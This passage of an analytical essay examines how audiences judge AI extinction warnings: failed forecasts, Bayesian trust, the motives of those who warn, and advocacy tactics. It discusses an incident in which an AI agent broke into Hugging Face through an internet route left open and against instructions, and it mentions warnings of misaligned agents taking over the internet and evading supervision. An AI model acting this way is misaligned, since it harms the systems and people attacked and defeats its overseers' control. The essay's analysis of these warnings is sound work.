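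Ehrlich had written that hundreds of millions would starve despite any crash programme begun at that point, so his defenders cannot excuse the prediction by saying that better farming prevented the disaster. His mistake was his certainty, since in 1968 it would have been reasonable to warn that they *might* starve unless harvests improved. The failure seems to have done little damage to his reputation among environmentalists, and in 1990 he received both a MacArthur Fellowship and a share of the Crafoord Prize. But people who already distrusted environmentalists routinely cited him in reply to later warnings about climate change, most of which he had nothing to do with.

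The astronomer Carl Sagan made a smaller mistake, which people could check within months. In January 1991, as war began in the Persian Gulf, he warned on television that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to cool the climate and damage harvests in South Asia. He compared the possible effects to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which was followed by a "year without a summer". Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and cooled the Gulf, but little of it reached the upper atmosphere, and it did not damage Asia's harvests.

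Sagan had also helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, which holds that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and cause worldwide famine. Nobody can test that theory safely, so critics treated the oil fires as a substitute test and counted the result against it. This was partly fair, because Sagan had used similar reasoning in both cases. But scattered wells in a desert don't burn like a city, and smoke from a firestorm might rise much higher. Sagan later listed the oil-fire forecast among his own errors in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). Admitting a mistake probably repairs some trust, though his critics continued to cite this one.

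### Disasters that people prevented

A warning may not come true because people heeded it, and successful precautions then remove the evidence that anyone needed them. Many people now call this the prevention paradox, though the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase in 1981 for a measure that greatly helps a population but offers little to each person in it. In the Bayesian model, an audience learns nothing about a source from a non-event if the precautions would have prevented the harm anyway, so trust should stay at 50 percent.

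The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the usual example. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so some systems would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide on repairs. On 1 January 2000 almost nothing went wrong, and many people decided that consultants had fooled them.

The Y2K bug was real, as engineers had seen when they set the clocks on test systems forward and the systems failed. Repairs also missed some faults. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results. But countries that had spent much less on repairs, such as Italy, also had few problems. This suggests that the gravest predictions, of failing power grids and empty shops, were exaggerated, and that some of the money was wasted. It doesn't prove that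 the repairs were useless, because some of these countries relied less on computers and many used software that its makers had already corrected elsewhere.

The ozone layer is a stronger case because scientists can trace how the harm was prevented. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. Instruments have since recorded the gases declining and the ozone beginning to recover, which makes it hard to dismiss the warning as a false alarm.

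People can say of Ehrlich's forecast, Y2K and ozone depletion alike that the experts predicted disaster and nothing happened. They can tell the three cases apart only by asking what would have happened without the precautions. The answer is detailed for ozone and partial for Y2K, and for Ehrlich it contradicts his own forecast.

### The record of dated AI warnings

Opponents of AI warnings often bring up GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It wrote unusually fluent English, and OpenAI held back the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. News outlets ran headlines saying the company thought its model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The model was weak by later standards, and people came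 to joke about OpenAI's caution.

OpenAI had claimed only that misuse was possible, and it described the delay as an experiment. Waiting nine months did very little harm, so by the cost-loss rule even a small risk might have justified it. But the delay probably didn't prevent much. Two graduate students built and released a model of similar size in August 2019, and no wave of abuse followed. Machine-written spam and fake reviews did become common some years later, with far better models. The warning was roughly right about the harm but premature for that model, though people who remember only the headline have no reason to give it any credit.

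Geoffrey Hinton made a bolder prediction in 2016, when he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2021. Although this was a forecast about jobs rather than a warning of catastrophe, people who hear Hinton estimate the chance of disaster may reasonably remember it, and under the Bayesian model they should trust his dates a little less.

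In 2023, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who shared the concern about extinction argued that the year's warnings led ordinary listeners to think the danger was only a few years away, though many researchers thought dangerous AI was more than a decade off. If those researchers were right, the warnings would look silly by about 2028, just as the real danger was approaching and politicians' support mattered most. The writer wanted advocates to say plainly that nobody knew the date and that the work had to begin early because it would take a long time. Others replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by then that nobody would accuse advocates of crying wolf. By late 2026 the replies looked more accurate, though the writer's advice about dates would have been sound either way.

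The most detailed dated forecast came two years later. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They wrote two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone. They said they were aiming for accuracy and invited others to write competing scenarios.

The title of AI 2027 sounded more definite than its forecast. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. A person could give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think the event would probably happen after 2028.

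Newspapers soon reported that the forecasters had retreated. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and had set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. But his group complained in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the news articles contained substantial errors. In January 2026, the press was already treating a forecast for 2027 as a missed deadline.

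Lifland and Kokotajlo then graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February they found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July. Their forecasts had already begun moving earlier again in April, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier and put the real pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's.

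In November they changed their minds more sharply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. They published quickly and admitted that their modelling might contain errors.

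Good forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, and these forecasters revised theirs in both directions and published their reasons. Someone who followed only the headlines would have seen the group announce 2027, take it back, and announce it again, and might well conclude that the group was guessing. As 2026 ended, the year in the title hadn't begun, so the central forecast had neither failed nor come true.

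### Sceptics whom progress overtook

In September 2026, Ball dismissed the views of AI insiders partly because, according to his article's subheading, most of their predictions had been wrong. The following month, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

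Todd was partly grading his own work, and over a period as short as 18 months, a run of fast progress would make anyone who expects speed look right. Hinton's claim about radiologists would have scored badly. But the pattern appears elsewhere. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it about 9 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

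In the Bayesian model, a sceptic who confidently says something won't happen loses as much trust when it does as an alarmist loses when a predicted disaster doesn't occur. I doubt the public judges the two so evenly. When a sceptic wrongly says AI will never do something, most people just see a useful new product, and few people check who said it was impossible.

Faster progress supports only part of an extinction warning. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2035 and a 20 percent chance that it kills everyone if it does. The total risk is 10 percent. If superintelligence then arrived, that person's estimate would double to 20 percent, but they would know no more than before about whether it would kill everyone. A forecaster who correctly predicted AI's progress in mathematics has earned much more trust about what AI will be able to do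 than about what goals it will have or whether people can control it.

### Why smaller incidents count as evidence

The last row of the Bayesian table cannot help anyone who warns of extinction. People who survive a hurricane trust the forecaster who predicted it more the next time, but no one would be left after an extinction to trust whoever predicted it. Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure". Someone who makes such forecasts can lose trust each time a predicted date passes, but can never regain it by being proved right.

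Advocates therefore need evidence that comes earlier. An incident is evidence of a danger to the extent that it was more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose a listener is 50 percent sure that AI agents are hard to control, and otherwise thinks companies are merely careless about security. She thinks a break-in like the one at Hugging Face had an 80 percent chance of happening by now in the first case and a 40 percent chance in the second. After the break-in, she should be about 67 percent sure that agents are hard to control.

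Ball in effect disputes those numbers. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the normal safeguards were switched off and that engineers had accidentally left the system a route to the internet. He adds that the operators could have shut it down at any time if they had been paying attention. If carelessness explains the break-in as well as loss of control does, the listener has learned nothing about the larger danger and should stay at 50 percent. An advocate can answer that those who gave the warnings always assumed companies would be careless, and that the theory predicts agents will use a route left open to them even against instructions. The Engagious focus groups found the incident persuasive, but that doesn't settle which side is right.

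People could reduce such disputes by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would count. Richards and colleagues, who think extinction from rogue AI extremely unlikely, have made a start by listing checkpoints at which they would consider the risk more serious. One is the full automation of mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, because until then AI depends on people to keep it running. Another is governments giving AI autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction.

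Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object that a superintelligence could behave well until it was strong enough to win, so the checkpoints might come too late or never appear. If they are right, a decade without incidents would be little reassurance. But an advocate who counts incidents as evidence of the danger, and doesn't count their absence as evidence against it, is asking to be believed whatever happens. Sagan had accepted a test that his critics could hold him to, and his prediction failed it.

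Amodei's warning that misaligned agents could take over the internet is easier to check because his window of 6 to 12 months ends in September 2027. But he said only that this could happen and gave no probability, so his supporters and critics may judge the result differently. If it doesn't happen, he may say that companies tightened their controls in time. The audience should give him credit for that only if someone can show an attempt that those controls stopped.

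## How audiences judge the motives of people who warn

A roofer knocks on a door and says the roof is about to fall in. He may have thirty years of good work behind him, but the homeowner still wants to know whether he would say the same about a sound roof. She can tell from his record how good his judgement is, but whether he is telling her what he really thinks also depends on his motive.

Suppose the roofer gives this warning at every house with a bad roof and at nine in ten houses with a good one. If the homeowner had thought her roof equally likely to be good or bad, his warning should raise her estimate that it is bad from 50 percent to only 53. A neighbour with nothing to sell might warn about every bad roof but only one good roof in ten, so his warning should raise her estimate to 91 percent. She could reason the same way about someone whose past warnings had failed, but judging motives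 doesn't require her to wait to see whether the roof falls. This makes it useful for judging warnings about extinction, where waiting for the outcome is no help.

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how people react to a speaker's interests. Pupils read an interview with either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest.

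An AI executive who says his product might kill everyone seems to be arguing against his own interests, like a criminal asking for stronger courts. Critics who call the warning a sales pitch think it serves his interests, and an audience that agrees with them has much less reason to believe him.

### What a costly signal can show

A costly signal is an act that someone insincere would find too burdensome. The economist Michael Spence used the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might pay graduates more even if their studies had taught them nothing useful. Able people can earn a degree with less effort, so a degree is a sign of ability. Expense alone doesn't make a signal convincing. A cynical company might spend $10 million advertising its concern for safety, just as a sincere one might, because both would get the same publicity.

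Resigning in protest can be a strong signal that someone believes their own warning. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says that Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity when he left Anthropic, and that Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Anyone who privately thought the danger was invented would have had good reason to keep the money.

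An audience that judges a warning sincere still doesn't know where the belief behind it came from. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI developer Ben Goertzel (2026) objects to the portrayal of Coxon as an ordinary programmer who suddenly became frightened by his own work. He says Coxon already had ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and funds much of the work on AI risk. Goertzel still calls the fear "heartfelt". If he is right about the history, Coxon's resignation shows that he meant what he said, but it is weaker evidence that he saw something alarming inside the companies. A resignation by someone who started the same jobs as a sceptic and became frightened would be stronger evidence.

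Executives who warn about AI while continuing to build it have a harder time being believed. In CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked why anyone who really believed in existential risk would work on AI at all. Executives usually answer that less careful rivals would build it anyway. Sincere and insincere executives would both say this, so it does little to help listeners tell them apart. Accepting something that hurt the company and was hard to reverse, such as a strict law, would be better evidence of sincerity. Amodei's promise to let in outside evaluators could hurt his company, because they may find embarrassing things, but the promise is voluntary and the company can withdraw it.

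An outside academic usually gives up little by warning, so the warning itself is weak evidence of sincerity. Audiences may still believe academics because they have less to gain by misleading anyone, though they do have books to sell and grants to win. An academic's signature on a warning also carries more information if they have refused to sign others. Gary Marcus signed the pause letter in March 2023 but not the extinction statement two months later. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that in October 2026 he still rejected talk of extinction while warning that AI would lead to deaths and that the White House's measures were inadequate.

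Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and respondents risked nothing by ticking a box. But the survey makes it hard to argue that only people selling AI claim to fear it.

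### Warnings as advertising

The law professor Ryan Calo made an early version of the charge that AI extinction warnings are marketing. Writing in Undark in 2023, soon after the statement on extinction risk, he asked why the people building AI were the ones raising the alarm. He suggested that discussing a distant threat costs companies less than fixing bias or job losses, and that a product able to end humanity must sound worth buying. He also thought most of the signatories were sincere.

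By autumn 2026, critics commonly charged that warnings of extinction from AI served as marketing for it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking enormous valuations need to be selling an enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could cause extinction. He calls the warnings of Coxon and Amodei part of the sale, "intentional or not". Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, argues similarly from the left that talk of extinction presents the insiders' work as deserving unprecedented investment.

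The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the industry imposed the story on everyone else. In his account, technology companies spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations ordinary people can't understand, and journalists then assumed that the people who make AI must know best. The history doesn't support his claim about where the story came from. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded, and Stephen Hawking, who had no AI company. He is more convincing about whom journalists treat as experts. When Geoffrey Hinton told a BBC interviewer that a risk above 10 percent was "not unreasonable", she reacted with astonishment but didn't question where the number came from.

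These critics mostly don't accuse insiders of lying. Ball thinks the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that people at the companies mean what they say. Karpf (2026) agrees in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. He adds that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it, and he is right that people can be sincerely mistaken.

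Amodei's past statements are good evidence that his fear is genuine. Alexander points to the record of a 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in the technology industry. A desire to sell Anthropic's products can't explain what he said then. Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them more freely in private, though the public has only his word for what he heard. If they were expressing fear to sell products, we would expect them to express more of it in public than in private.

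Alexander concludes that the stories about hype, distraction and friendly regulation are all "clearly false". His evidence refutes the idea that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't show that the warnings bring them no benefit. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated the difference in 1983 with bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers support it because they can then sell illegally without competition. With AI, the same person can sincerely believe a warning and also profit from it.

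### Whether fear brings in money

Marcus says that a decade of predictions that AI will kill us all has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and that venture capitalists invest billions more every time someone makes one. He offers no figures. Investment did rise along with the warnings, but better models could have caused both.

The order of events in 2023 doesn't support his argument. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January, after ChatGPT became hugely popular and two months before the pause letter. Companies that play down the danger have attracted money too. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, became the world's most valuable company under a chief executive who dismisses such fears. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, describes hardware companies publicly rejecting the warnings, which would be odd if fear reliably increased demand for AI.

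Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reported themes that included entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies seem to prefer advertising AI to customers as a way to get things done. Extinction warnings might work better as a pitch to investors, who care more about how large a technology could become. A month after Coxon's thread, Serazio noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings. These plans don't show that the warnings raised either company's value, because investors could also see how quickly its models were improving.

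A fairer test would give investors the same description of a company, add an extinction warning to half the copies, and ask what they would pay for its shares. The result might depend on who gave the warning. A warning from Anthropic could also suggest that Anthropic is the careful company to buy from, which an outside academic's warning wouldn't do.

### Whether fear brings friendly rules

*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) summarises critics' suspicion that public worry will lead to regulation, and that the leading companies will shape it so that new ones can't afford to compete. According to the theory of regulatory capture, an industry can gain control of the rules meant to restrain it. One reason established companies might want to is that fixed costs are a greater burden on smaller competitors. A $20 million safety audit is 0.2 percent of the budget of a company that spends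 $10 billion a year, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $40 million.

Sam Altman gave this suspicion some support in May 2023, when he told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. But that month he also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the EU's rules were too hard to follow. He withdrew the threat within days, but OpenAI also lobbied to weaken parts of the EU law. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, which the governor vetoed. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a milder California bill that passed.

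OpenAI's record looks more like an effort to avoid rules than to capture them. Anthropic's support for regulation is better evidence of sincerity, but SB 53 required little change from the company, since it made large developers publish safety plans of a kind that Anthropic already published. The two California measures also fit the capture theory poorly because they targeted the biggest developers. SB 1047 mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 put its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A growing rival could still reach those thresholds and find the rules expensive.

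The charge of self-interest is harder to answer for Amodei's proposal that leading companies agree to limit the rate of progress. Leading companies benefit when everyone agrees to slow down, and competition law forbids many such agreements for that reason. Amodei may believe that the limits would save lives and still profit from them. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) argues that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how society governs it, a worry people can share without doubting anyone's honesty.

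Most Americans seem to distrust the leaders of AI companies and still worry about human survival. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in these leaders, and only 3 percent had a lot. Yet 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival, so at least 47 percent must have been both distrustful and concerned. As further evidence, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

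Distrust of the executives has therefore not stopped people from worrying about what the executives warn of. People may have heard the warning from others, or they may find AI more frightening because they distrust whoever runs it. The poll asked about trust in general, though, and someone who distrusts Altman might still believe him when he says his product is dangerous.

### Truth, sincerity and rightness

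The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished between trying to reach an understanding with people and trying to influence them by other means, such as hidden agendas or authority. Someone who wants to reach an understanding has to say something that is true, that they mean, and that is right by the norms that apply. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) applies these three standards to the argument that AI surpassing human intelligence could cause extinction, and concludes that it fails all of them.

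Westerstrand and colleagues argue that intelligence and consciousness can't be reduced to physical matter, so it makes little sense to expect engineers to build a machine more intelligent than people. They add that language models only calculate which words are likely to appear together. But the danger depends on what a system can do, and a machine could plan an attack even if it understood nothing in the human sense. The AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 mathematical olympiad solved the problems, whether or not the process counts as understanding. Westerstrand and colleagues also accept that AI would be an existential risk if people put it in charge of nuclear weapons. They fairly blame the people in that case, but the danger to humanity is the same whoever is responsible.

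They are more careful about sincerity. They note that Altman warned of extinction while running a company whose mission is to build such systems, and that Elon Musk signed the pause letter while apparently investing in an AI company of his own. They admit that they can't know anyone's motives and that some people who make the argument believe it, but they still conclude that the argument itself lacks sincerity. This seems mistaken, because only speakers can be sincere or insincere. An executive who repeats an academic's argument to attract investors doesn't make the academic less honest or the argument weaker.

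Westerstrand and colleagues' case on rightness relies partly on rejecting longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. But people don't need that view to oppose extinction, since most of the eight billion people alive now want to stay alive. Their point about who gets to speak is better, because even a true and sincere warning can come from a discussion that left out most of the people it concerns. In October 2023, 122 organisations signed an open letter to Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, complaining that industry voices dominated the discussion of AI.

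### Coxon's character and the party divide

Habermas's distinction also applies to the people who answered Coxon, many of whom talked about him instead of the danger. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks, the president's adviser, suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Parker Thayer, a researcher quoted by Ough, saw it as the start of a public relations operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Musk called the affair a "psy op". Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, but defended him against false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and against the charge, made without real evidence, that he was a Democratic operative.

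Some of the people who belittled Coxon also disliked Musk and the president. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, put "AI researcher" in quotation marks and stressed that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, without mentioning his longer time at OpenAI. Ball called him a junior researcher. It is fair to ask about seniority, but the answer helps readers judge how much Coxon knew rather than why he spoke.

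Thayer raised a real conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn fund many groups that warn about AI and are also investors in Anthropic. But Thayer's theory fits badly with the capture charge. Regulating AI "into oblivion" would ruin the leading companies, including Anthropic, and their investors would have little reason to want that. Sacks is also a technology investor, and anyone who discounts warnings because of the speaker's investments should discount reassurances for the same reason.

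Suspicion of motives was central to President Trump's reply. He asked why the heads of AI companies would want to be regulated, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. The question is reasonable, and the capture theory is one possible answer. But he also called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said that he was a sufficient guardrail, as ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes him as recasting the debate in starkly personal terms. Supporters who accept those terms can reject a warning based only on who gave it.

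Concern about AI now differs by politics, though the size of the gap depends on the question. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares opinion in 2023 and September 2026, and its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers opinion later that month.

| Poll | What it measured | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
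| YouGov, 2023 | Concern that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concern that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | View that AI's risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | View that there is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |

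The gap opened because liberals' concern rose by 19 points in three years while conservatives' hardly moved. Two readings so far apart can't show when this happened or whether the president's attacks had anything to do with it. The attacks don't seem to have made conservatives much less worried than they were in 2023, but may have kept some from becoming more worried.

American opinion on climate change split in a similar way. In the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that global warming had begun, but by 2008 Democrats were more than 30 percentage points more likely to say so. Republicans and Democrats still agree on a good deal about AI. Ortutay and Sanders, reporting on the October AP-NORC poll for the Associated Press, write that about eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and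 that worries about the technology cross party lines. Sixty-seven percent disapprove of how Trump is handling AI, but few think either party would handle it better.

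## How strongly advocates should speak

For about a decade, wealthy donors worried about AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that campaigners had begun using online video to reach the wider public. A researcher can send a think tank a long paper full of qualifications, but a short video or a meeting with a busy legislator leaves room for only a few sentences. Even people who think the danger is serious disagree about what those sentences should say.

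### The case for plain speech

Nate Soares argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that advocates do harm by sounding embarrassed, because listeners notice the shame and treat the belief as shameful too. He recalls encouraging guests at a dinner to tell an elected official what they really feared. Their boldest suggestion was that AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with the worry that superintelligence could wipe everyone out, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

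Soares's best evidence is the response to advance copies of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that most of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction didn't reply, that most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public.

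The endorsements suggest that blunt language needn't end a conversation with a security official. They don't show that it works better than milder language, because nobody sent a milder book to a similar group. An endorser may also disagree with the book's main claim. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. His endorsement appears in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement.

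Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the problem one actually believes in, which a speaker can do politely. He approves of saying "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" if the speaker believes it, but objects when someone who fears superintelligence talks only about terrorists with bioweapons. Less worried people can follow the same advice. One commenter who rejects the claim in the book's title suggested saying, without apology, that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. Another warned against presenting a contentious claim as obvious, because listeners may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid and withhold their real objections.

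Soares and a friend who helped write SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks, drew opposite lessons from the governor's veto. Soares had advised the drafters to talk explicitly about extinction. His friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form, while Soares thought it was too timid, because people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to respond by asking companies for annual reports. Soares admits the veto fits both explanations.

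Some allies recommend avoiding the word "extinction" and talking instead about lost jobs, bioterrorism or data centres' water use. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people notice when a speaker argues without conviction, and that many officials are already willing to discuss superintelligence. They add that a remedy for deepfakes wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to the threat of extinction. The point about remedies is the strongest, because it holds however audiences react. The claim about officials rests mostly on private conversations, which officials who find the subject ridiculous are less likely to have with Soares.

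Some American politicians had become more outspoken by September 2026. Bernie Sanders was arranging a bipartisan briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", and Senator Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But by then they had a real incident to talk about, so blunt advocacy alone doesn't explain the change.

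### Saying "extinction" to legislators

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has published unusually detailed accounts of using the word "extinction" with politicians. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians or their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. She asked them to support a statement that begins by saying Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. When ControlAI first showed the statement to some MPs and staffers, they all said nobody would sign anything containing that word. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it by February 2026.

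The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find. The number then grew steadily with each briefing. Once it reached 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues and recruitment became easier. This is how one would expect common knowledge to spread.

lgonza and a co-author, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, about 9 percent of the members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed afterwards. Two debates in the House of Lords followed, and a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not yet considered it. Andrea Miotti, in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, also credits the organisation's work with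 leading to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament.

lgonza and the co-author, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI and say so, compare it with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, recruited 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, so ControlAI was faster. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask collected 412 MPs' signatures in three and a half years. Those MPs signed only a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little, but the campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI had not yet won a law.

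These figures disprove the prediction that nobody would sign, but they can't show that the word "extinction" helped. No similar group of politicians received the same briefing without that word, and those who agreed to a meeting may have been more open to the subject. The statement is also fairly mild. It attributes the extinction warning to experts, so signatories don't have to estimate the risk themselves. It praises specialised AI and asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. García Martínez says ControlAI later argued for a prohibition. The number of signatories who publicly support one would be a better test of blunt language.

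ControlAI could also run an experiment, opening a random half of its next 160 meetings with extinction and the rest with another danger it takes seriously, such as cyberattacks. An experiment of this size would reliably detect only a large difference in sign-up rates, of at least about 22 percentage points, but it would be better evidence than either side has now.

García Martínez advises advocates to be blunt about the danger and modest about what they know. She recommends saying how certain one is of each claim and admitting when a question lies outside one's expertise, because legislators hear from confident lobbyists all the time. After a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" she also began proposing next steps much earlier in her briefings.

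### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend leading with jobs and children, the themes that did best in their message test. They hope for what they call spillover. For example, public anger about suicides linked to chatbots might produce laws on safety testing, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection. Regulators could then use the powers these laws gave them against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually came together.

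They acknowledge that the plan could stall. Legislators might set an age limit for chatbots, parents might feel the problem was solved, and nobody would have gained any power over more dangerous systems. Spillover therefore depends on campaigners continuing to push after their first success.

Whether spillover would be enough depends on the remedy an advocate wants. An inspector with access to an unreleased model could test it for harmful advice to teenagers and for attempts to evade supervision. But a law requiring tests only before sale wouldn't cover a dangerous model a company keeps for its own use. It would also fall far short of the international ban Yudkowsky and Soares want. Leading with jobs and children therefore makes more sense for someone who wants audits than for someone who wants a ban.

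The disagreement with ControlAI is partly about audiences. Trippenbach and colleagues tested single sentences on the general public, while García Martínez had a whole meeting to answer a legislator's questions. One organisation could reasonably talk about jobs to interest voters and discuss extinction with politicians, as long as it didn't hide either message from the other audience.

### Amodei's warning against "doomerism"

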